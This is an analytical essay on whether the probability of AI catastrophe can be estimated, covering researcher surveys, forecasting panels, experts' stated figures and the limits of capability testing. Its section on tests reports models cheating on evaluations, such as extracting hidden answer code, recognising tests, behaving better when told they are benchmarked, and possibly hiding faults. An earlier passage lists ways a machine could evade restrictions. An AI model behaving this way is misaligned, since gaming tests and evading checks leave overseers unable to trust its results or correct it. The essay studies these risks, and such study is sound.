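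The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is. We know from experience why people skip parties, but nobody has such experience with superintelligence, so the list of stories may be incomplete. Dung thought of a fifth story soon after the first four were published. The bounds also hold only if the person supplying the credences gets each one right, so the true risk could lie outside them.

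Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred are more hopeful about a ban, suggesting that rapid automation could cause enough unrest to make one politically possible. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery in England, and that unemployed workers in one country have little influence over AI policy in another. Rapid automation would also make AI harder to give up, and they say they don't know how to weigh that against the extra support for a ban, so their reply gives little guidance on what value to assign *b*.

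Kate Vredenburgh asks about futures in which people survive at a miserable standard of living, which the definition of doom leaves out. Cappelen and colleagues agree that it does, but think such futures would need a special explanation, because an AI that competed with us for resources would have as much reason to push us below subsistence as to push us down to it.

### Asking AI researchers

Whichever list of steps someone uses, she supplies the probabilities herself. Surveys collect many people's credences but not the reasoning behind them.

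AI Impacts runs the largest series of surveys about extreme outcomes. It surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. The Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) describes the design of the latest survey. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI research venues. It received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

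*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the main question from the 2023 round, which asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question sets no date and combines two different outcomes. A respondent who thinks extinction is nearly impossible and permanent disempowerment quite likely can give the same answer as one who thinks the reverse. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about that round all reported some version of the claim that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. But the researchers had not given a probability for extinction alone, because nobody had asked them for one.

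Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. According to the essayist Hanania, a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, with some as high as 100%. His conclusion that the field "can't agree on anything" is slightly overstated, since most respondents put the probability above 1%. But a researcher who answers 1% and one who answers 25% disagree about how the world works, and the median of 10% doesn't represent either view.

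The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but opinion changed much less than that suggests. The mean answer to the same question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to give round numbers, and when many answer 5% and many others 10%, the median can double if only a few people switch from one to the other. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In 2024, the share was 51% across three versions of the question.

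In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked a separate group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general. But any such catastrophe would also be caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than AI catastrophe as a whole. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine. If so, the estimates in these surveys depend partly on how vividly the question describes the danger.

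The same researchers also gave very different dates for similar milestones. In the 2024 round, they estimated a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they didn't give the same odds that every occupation could be automated until 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

The survey result is also uncertain because of who responded. AI Impacts thinks that its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. Nine in ten of those invited didn't respond. If 51% of respondents but only 30% of nonrespondents would have given a probability of at least 10%, the true share among everyone invited would be about 32%. The 30% is only an illustration, and nonrespondents might instead be more worried than respondents. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that misunderstandings have led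 people to underestimate how robust its methods are.

A self-selected audience can give very different results. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, people answered a version of the same question before the discussion began. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean answer was 50.5%, and attributes the difference from the researchers' answers partly to who came and partly to changes in the wording and in AI itself.

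People who give a probability of 10% also don't necessarily think about the danger much. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. Portfolio observes that the results are compatible. A person can think a disaster has a 10% chance of happening eventually and still worry more about deepfakes this year.

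*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the most recent use of the AI Impacts question. Researchers put the question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November, and the median answer was 10%. These answers should not be counted as 241 independent opinions, because the models learned from much the same text, including news reports of AI researchers' answers to the same question.

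### Forecasters and 10% of humanity

Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compares experts with "superforecasters", people who have predicted shorter-term events unusually well. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The median probability that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 12% among the experts and about 2% among the superforecasters. The two groups argued with each other for months and hardly changed their minds.

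Those figures are now old, but they show how much an estimate depends on which outcome is being estimated. The experts' median probability for a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was four times their median for extinction. Neither figure measures disempowerment, which can happen without killing anyone. A disaster could also kill a tenth of humanity and leave survivors who recovered with their institutions intact.

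The Forecasting Research Institute's current panel answered a similar question between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Panellists estimated the probability, in each of two scenarios, that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The experts' medians were as follows:

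| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute describes this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Calculating an overall probability also requires estimating how likely each scenario is. Someone who thought these were the only two possibilities and gave rapid progress a 30% chance would estimate the risk by 2100 at 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%.

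Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100. The Institute also calculated the share of this risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was about two thirds. Experts who gave a higher share argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. On that view, whether a catastrophe counts as "caused by AI" depends partly on how forecasters classify it. If terrorists use a chatbot to help make a virus, one forecaster may attribute the deaths to AI and another to pandemics.

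Forecasts also include guesses about what people will do to protect themselves. The same panel gave an even chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A reader of Hanania's essay pointed out that low forecasts don't show that regulation is unnecessary, since the forecasters may be assuming there will be regulation. Dupuy found a similar problem in warnings, which people can make false by acting on them.

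Panels can disagree sharply even about smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their views between rounds. Its 272 participants judged that, if nothing changed, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. For the most dangerous kind, AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5%, according to a chart in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). A catastrophe here means something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far less than would threaten humanity's future.

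The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an even less severe outcome, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened at all, a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031. That is lower than the other panel's probability for a worse disaster of a single kind, even though the Institute's question covered disasters of any kind. Part of the gap may come from what each study counts, because losses from many small frauds could reach $100 billion without any one event doing so. The rest is probably a real disagreement between the two groups of experts, and neither study provides a reason to trust one group over the other.

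### Figures from people in the field

In September 2026 several well-known researchers publicly gave probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Jacob Coxon had resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the probability above 10% within the next decade. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this is his own view, not Anthropic's, and that he considers the risk from present models low. He worries about a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

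Such figures change easily when they are repeated. In the summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), "researchers" give a chance of more than 10% that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade". The estimate came from one researcher, Hubinger, who was referring to the next ten years.

The same week, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade didn't seem an unreasonable estimate. "Nobody knows how to estimate it," he added, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. In August he had given CNN a range of 10% to 20% and said that anyone who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess". His estimates are consistent with these caveats, because a person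 can have a credence of 10% without a method that would oblige anyone else to share it.

Higher figures have appeared since. A note in the October 2026 paper *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites two of them, and Scribner lists several older ones.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
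| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | No period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, reportedly | Human extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10% to 25% | A catastrophic outcome | No period given |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom", undefined | No period given |
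| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "Doom", undefined | No period given |

Figures like these are probabilities of at least four different claims, although International Business Times Australia describes them as different numbers on the same claim. Williams's 70% does not cover the case in which governments act, so he could consistently think extinction unlikely. Amodei's range includes outcomes that many people would survive. Scribner reports that when people say "doom", some mean extinction while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Yann LeCun thinks every such figure is a wild guess and will say only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

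The people in the table are not a representative sample of any group. Researchers who think the danger is negligible have little reason to announce an estimate, and journalists have little reason to print it. But people who work at the AI companies have seen systems that nobody outside has tested, so their worry could reflect evidence that the forecasting panels lack.

The figure of 10% comes up often, but for different outcomes over different periods, so it does not represent a consensus. AI researchers gave it as their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment at any time. It was also the median expert forecast for a tenth of humanity dying by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly, and Hinton's estimate for everyone dying within ten years. The forecasting panel's experts put the chance of a tenth of humanity dying by 2050 at only 5%, even with rapid progress, so Hinton and Hubinger think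 a worse disaster is at least twice as likely in less than half the time.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a survey of AI researchers' views about the pace of AI development, rather than their probability estimates. More than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In December 2024, when AI Impacts asked which pace of development would make people most optimistic about the next five years, only 34% chose a slower one. The samples and questions differ, so the difference in results may not reflect a change in opinion.

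Some researchers prefer to state the danger in words. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in September that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He names the outcome, an irreversible loss of control, more exactly than most people who give a percentage. But one reader may take "meaningful" to mean 2% and another 30%, and neither can tell whether he is more worried than Hubinger.

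## Predicting an agent more intelligent than its predictor

Anyone who estimates the probability of an AI catastrophe has to predict, at least roughly, what a superintelligence would do. People who forecast wars and elections are predicting others about as intelligent as themselves. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that anyone could predict a greater intelligence. In a 1993 essay quoted at length in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), he wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology carefully had come up against "an opaque wall across the future".

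Yudkowsky agrees that we cannot foresee the choices of a more intelligent agent, but he thinks we can often foresee their outcome. The engineers who built the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would play to win, and it beat the world champion. Similarly, we can predict that a kettle will boil without tracking any of its molecules. The kettle is easier to predict, however, because the movements of its molecules average out, whereas a single unforeseen action by a superintelligence might determine the whole outcome.

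Yampolskiy turned Vinge's point into a short proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would therefore be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

At most, this argument rules out predicting *every* decision, and Yampolskiy accepts that people might still do better than chance. It also assumes that anyone who can predict a decision could have made it unaided. But an engineer who barely knows the rules of chess can predict a chess program's moves by giving the same positions to a second copy. This would be less helpful with a superintelligence, since the copy might be as dangerous as the original. Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows with the difference in intelligence. But a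 perfect player of noughts and crosses doesn't surprise people, and a program that is worse than people overall can surprise them by considering options they would not.

He concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible. But we can sometimes guarantee an outcome without predicting the actions that lead to it. An engineer can be sure that a well-written chess program will make only legal moves, even without knowing what those moves will be. Vinge's point does not settle whether people could have any such guarantee about a superintelligence, which depends on the arguments about uncontrollability.

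### What the chess analogy needs

Chess ratings make Yudkowsky's point exact. In the Elo system, if one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's,

expected score of the stronger player = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A gap of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. A gap of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and a gap of 1,200 points gives 1/1.001, or about 0.999. So as the gap widens, the weaker player becomes worse at guessing her opponent's next move and surer that she will lose. Contributors to the website Arbital call this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty".

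The formula applies to a known game such as chess, where the rules are fixed and both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who gives up his queen before the first move may lose to a good club player, even though neither player's rating has changed. A struggle between humans and a superintelligence would have neither fixed rules nor equal starting positions.

Ratings also come from many past games. Two players who have never met can compare ratings because both have played other people, who have played others in turn. No superintelligence has competed with anyone for control of the world. It would by definition be far ahead of humans, but we can't express that lead in rating points.

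The gap in capability between present AI systems is itself hard to measure. In chess, a gap of 400 Elo points means the same thing among beginners as among grandmasters. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no such scale, because everything people measure is related to capability but not identical to it. The best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It was developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

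A single rating also works for chess because chess is one activity. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company's agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If a superintelligence had abilities this uneven, its success against humans would depend on which abilities the conflict required.

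Finally, the chess calculation takes the players' goals for granted. A grandmaster playing against his eight-year-old daughter might let her win, and nobody can tell from his rating whether he will. The same goes for a superintelligence. Ignoring draws, and assuming that it would take control only if its goals conflicted with ours,

probability that it takes control = probability that its goals conflict with ours × probability that it wins if they do.

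Suppose a superintelligence has the equivalent of a 1,200-point chess rating advantage over humans. Someone who puts the probability of a conflict of goals at 10% then gets a probability of humans losing control of just under 10%, and someone who puts the conflict at 90% gets just under 90%. With an 800-point advantage, these would fall to 9.9% and 89.1%. Once a superintelligence is clearly stronger, almost all of the disagreement is about its goals, and the chess analogy provides no evidence about those.

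In a reply to Vinge, Bostrom suggested predicting what a superintelligence will do by working out which values the most influential people are likely to hold when the first one appears, since its creators can influence what it values. That would leave a fairly small number of possible futures. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers cannot choose which goals a system ends up with, knowing the creators' values helps very little.

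Arbital points out that we can often understand a design without knowing its purpose. If we found superconducting cables in an alien machine, we could guess that they carried power efficiently. Similarly, the instrumental convergence thesis lets us predict that a superintelligence would gather energy and resources, which is more useful than predicting that "it will get what it wants". But we still couldn't predict how much it would take or whether it would leave people alone, and a system successfully built to respect people's wishes could gather energy too.

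### Options and concepts that people lack

In chess, both players can list every legal move. People trying to predict a superintelligence may not know what its options are, and may even lack the concepts to describe them. These two kinds of ignorance affect probabilities differently.

Suppose a museum guard expects a burglary tonight. He thinks there is a 50% chance that the thief will come through the front door, a 30% chance that she will use the back door and a 20% chance that she will use the skylight. The alarms miss 10% of thieves at the front, 20% at the back and 50% at the skylight. The probability that she gets in unnoticed is then

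0.5 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 50% = 21%.

The guard does not know which way she will come, but he can handle that uncertainty with ordinary probability theory. If she knows the alarms as well as he does, he should expect her at the skylight, and the figure rises to 50%. So her intelligence makes her easier to predict, even though it also makes her harder to stop.

Suppose there is also a tunnel that the guard has never heard of. Economists and philosophers call this ignorance *unawareness*. His three probabilities already add up to 100%, so they leave no room for the tunnel. He could set aside some probability for "a way in that I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis, but he can't work out how much from what he knows about the doors and the skylight. If he assumes that such a route would always work, the overall risk is about 29% when he gives the catch-all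 10%, and about 53% when he gives it 40%. The result depends more on the catch-all than on anything he knows about the alarms.

Someone then tells the guard about the tunnel. Bayesian updating, the usual rule for learning from evidence, doesn't cover this case, because it only moves probability between possibilities he has already listed. Under reverse Bayesianism, a proposal from economics, he should keep the old possibilities in the same proportions. If he gives the tunnel 40%, the remaining 60% divides into 30% for the front door, 18% for the back door and 12% for the skylight. This works only if the new possibility gives no information about the old ones. A thief who has studied old maps of the sewers, for example, has probably studied the roof as well, so the skylight should become more likely relative to the two doors. Even when the rule works, the guard has to choose the 40% himself.

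He might base the size of the catch-all on how often thieves have surprised museum guards. Yampolskiy quotes a similar argument, that earlier discoveries about how to manipulate people often came as a surprise, so we should expect a superintelligence to find more ways. We have less reason to expect surprises in well-understood subjects. Chemists, for example, can be confident that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents.

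Unawareness can also make a danger look worse than it is. People may think of new safeguards, just as Dung thought of a fifth way for humanity to survive that Cappelen and colleagues had not listed. But an attacker needs only one route that the defender has not blocked, so unconsidered options tend to favour the attacker, especially if the attacker is better at finding them.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, call an agent "strongly cognitively uncontainable" if it can win by means we "wouldn't understand even if we caught a glimpse of them in advance". The commander of a tenth-century castle, for example, could not have thought of a guided missile, because he had no concept of electronics or jet propulsion. He therefore could not have given a probability to an attack by one. A catch-all such as "an attack by some unknown means" would technically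 have covered it, but he would have had no track record from which to estimate how likely such an attack was.

A medieval lord could not have described the weapons of an army from a thousand years in the future. But if someone had told him that such an army was on its way, he could still have given a probability to the claim that his castle would fall, and he would have been right to expect defeat. So we may be able to predict an outcome even when we lack the concepts to describe how it would happen. We can already understand the claim that humans can no longer correct or reverse the decisions that shape their future, whatever methods might bring this about. It could be much harder to say what such a future would be worth. If a superintelligence filled the world with minds or activities that our ideas of happiness and freedom do not fit, we might be confident that humans had lost control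 but have no idea whether this was an existential catastrophe.

### Whether a model could test the danger

With no past cases to learn from, we might hope to work out the danger in theory. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examined what a formal model would need in order to do this. They started from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Their "extinction-level" version is the hypothesis that virtually any goal people specify would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme. For example, a machine told to maximise the number of smiling humans might fill the solar system with microscopic pictures of them. Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

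They set out a typical argument for it. Any goal we specify will be imperfect, because ideas like "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics. By instrumental convergence, the machine would then take apart the surroundings that humans need to live. Restrictions would not stop a powerful enough machine. In their illustration, someone draws a chalk circle around a robot and tells it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act on its behalf, build a helper from its own parts, damage its cameras so it no longer sees the line, or do something nobody foresaw.

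We can test an argument with an inaccurate model, but the model has to include what the argument is about. If someone says that a rocket aimed at the Moon will miss because the Moon moves, we can't test that claim with a model in which the Moon stands still. Kovarik and colleagues apply this reasoning to each step of the argument for extinction. The table lists the conditions they arrive at, each with an example that fails it.

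| Condition | Example that fails |
|---|---|
| Ideas such as "harm" are not basic parts of the model | A game with one button labelled "help" and another labelled "harm" |
| The machine can alter or dismantle almost anything | An online conference venue whose contents nobody can change |
| Some outcome represents human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a boat crash |
| The machine has some way around restrictions, such as copying itself or influencing others | A model of the Earth built inside the video game Minecraft |
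| Whoever chose the model tried to make it reasonably accurate | Chess as a model of war between medieval kingdoms |

A rigorous proof also requires that, for each goal under study, excellent experts can find a nearly optimal strategy for the machine and prove that it is nearly optimal. They can do this for some variants of poker and various toy problems. The real world satisfies every condition in the table, but nobody could work out optimal strategies for it. Each condition makes a model more complicated, so a model that satisfies them all may be too complicated for anyone to solve.

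The alternative is to experiment, but that might involve building more and more powerful AI, and so creating the danger the experiments were supposed to measure. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction from AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

Kovarik and colleagues accept that a model too complicated for proofs could still be useful for experiments. Climate scientists, for example, cannot solve their models exactly, but they run them on computers and compare the results with the weather of past decades. The greater obstacle seems to be that researchers have no observations of superintelligence to compare with such a model. Proving the hypothesis would not produce a probability either, because it concerns machines that can optimise without limit and does not specify how much optimisation would be dangerous. Still, Kovarik and colleagues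 think researchers may be able to divide the problem into parts and study them separately.

### Tests that a model can influence

Researchers can already study some of these parts in current systems, such as how long a task a system can complete and whether it follows restrictions. But the system being tested can affect the result, which is a weakness that most scientific evidence does not have.

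In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

- If cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
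- If METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, the horizon was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counted as success, the horizon was more than 270 hours.

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. More tests of the same kind would narrow the intervals, but they wouldn't settle which scoring rule to use, because each rule measures something different. Someone who wants to use the model as a programmer needs to know what it can do by permitted means, while someone worried about loss of control also wants to know what it can do by forbidden ones. Even for the second purpose, the 270-hour figure should not be taken literally, because a model that finds the answer key to a long task has not shown that it can do weeks of work.

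METR still judged, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend, that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems and could not fully automate AI research. Other evidence can therefore limit what is plausible even when one measurement fails.

Models can also recognise tests. OpenAI says its models get better at this with each generation, for instance by noticing inconsistencies in simulated tools (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

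One worry is that models behave well only when they think someone is testing them. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post from November, describes a possible case. In a task designed to tempt models into cheating, Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not a deliberate trap, so its good record on traps may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

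Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Infobae describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared how well six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The results apparently depended on what the models thought the test was measuring. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only roughly and that six models are a small sample. But if they are right, simply assuming that models are worse than they look does not correct for test recognition.

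Comparisons between models have the same problem. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. In peralice's set of traps, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so the figures may both be correct, but neither is a general rate of cheating for Opus 5.5. A low score could also mean that a model is honest, recognises the traps, or some of both.

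For this reason, METR found some reassurance in the *bad* behaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its faults were fairly obvious and OpenAI had reported them, which suggests that OpenAI would also have caught something worse. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. As with the two superintelligences that had identical records, good behaviour alone can't show whether a model is harmless or hiding its faults. METR thinks only deep access to a company's internal systems could show which it is.

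### Hard to estimate and impossible to estimate

The tests may still show how fast models' time horizons are growing, even if they mismeasure the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error in those times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because an error that changes every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how quickly they double. ErnestScribbler adds that one possible bias, stronger human testers on the harder tasks, could affect the doubling time too, and asks METR for the data needed to check.

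A steady trend can also mislead forecasters. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that a model solves without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers' median prediction was that time horizons on such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably already has a time horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model solves nearly everything in the test suite.

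Other evidence suggests that test results exaggerate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check, whereas real work is messy. OpenAI estimated that by October its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice as many as in March. That is rapid progress, but well short of a 50% success rate on 11-hour tasks. The figures don't contradict each other, because the tasks and agents differ, but the gap shows that it is risky to infer practical ability from a benchmark.

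METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) published the results in November and reported that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Taking over from humans would presumably require a good deal of this kind of judgement, so tests of coding alone could make a system look closer to taking over than it is.

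Some uncertainty exists only because companies keep evidence secret. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent from August to October studying internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. They could learn more if Anthropic released that evidence, though METR's researchers remained unsure how to interpret it.

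All these quantities are hard to estimate, but better tests, more data or more access can improve the estimates. The probability that a superintelligence would take control, however, may be impossible to estimate the way insurers estimate the probability of a house fire, because nobody can safely build up a record of past cases or list all the options such a system would have.

Some probability estimates are still better supported than others. If the evidence supports at most a 30% chance that anyone will build a superintelligence by 2040, the probability that one takes control by then is at most 30%, however little we understand about its options. A minimum above zero is harder to justify, because it would require a minimum for the probability that the system's goals conflict with ours, which better measurements of AI capabilities will not provide.

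## Whether the estimates can guide decisions

Governments have to decide what to do about superintelligence even if nobody can estimate the danger well. Some proposed measures, such as halting development of the most advanced AI, would be very costly, and their supporters often cite a P(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor (2024, reissued 2026) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no government should act on such figures.

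### The case against P(doom)

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must justify the restriction to those who lose by it. If it uses a forecaster's number to stop companies from releasing AI models openly, the forecaster must therefore be able to explain that number, which someone offering odds on a horse race doesn't have to do. Narayanan and Kapoor know of three ways to explain such a number and think all three fail for AI.

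One way to estimate a probability is to count how often an event occurred in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk this way. For AI, people have suggested reference classes such as the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. They accept that this problem is a matter of degree, since no reference class is ever clearly correct.

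A good theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones. Because they know how the size of an impact relates to its frequency, they can work out how often a large one should happen. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government.

The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's record, but a good record on elections is weak evidence that she can forecast something as different as an AI takeover. There is also a statistical problem. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better score under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion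 under another. They conclude that nobody can detect whether a forecaster systematically exaggerates small risks.

That conclusion is too strong, because the scores cover all the forecasts, and the two forecasters in this example disagree about only one event in a hundred. Someone who checked only the events to which the second forecaster gave 1% would find the fault much sooner. The true probabilities of those events average 0.5%, so about 10 in 2,000 would happen, not the 20 that her forecasts imply. But this check would still require waiting for the outcomes of 2,000 forecasts, and none of the events would be a takeover by a superintelligence.

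In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and adds that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and have always been wrong. The second point is weak because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

The economist Tim Harford (2026) makes a different criticism in *The problem with P(doom)*. He asks what the forecasts are for, since people also make predictions to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation. Even a sincere and accurate forecast may not help with the decision at hand. In one of his examples, planners at a mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been right, but they didn't ask whether people would do their computing on mainframes or on laptops and games consoles. Likewise, a regulator who had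 a correct P(doom) of 10% could not tell from it whether to worry more about a system that escapes from a laboratory or about companies that gradually hand their decisions to AI, and different policies would help in each case.

Harford sees more use in forecasts of smaller disasters, such as an AI accident that kills a thousand people. We can check those forecasts, and we might learn something about larger risks from the results. That inference depends on whether small and large disasters have the same causes. If a superintelligence behaved well until it was sure of winning, there would be no small disasters to learn from.

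### When doing nothing is also a choice

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) answers the complaint about unreliable numbers with the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, lost in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, predicted that the seals could fail catastrophically. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours against launching. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman later surveyed put it at about 1 in 100.

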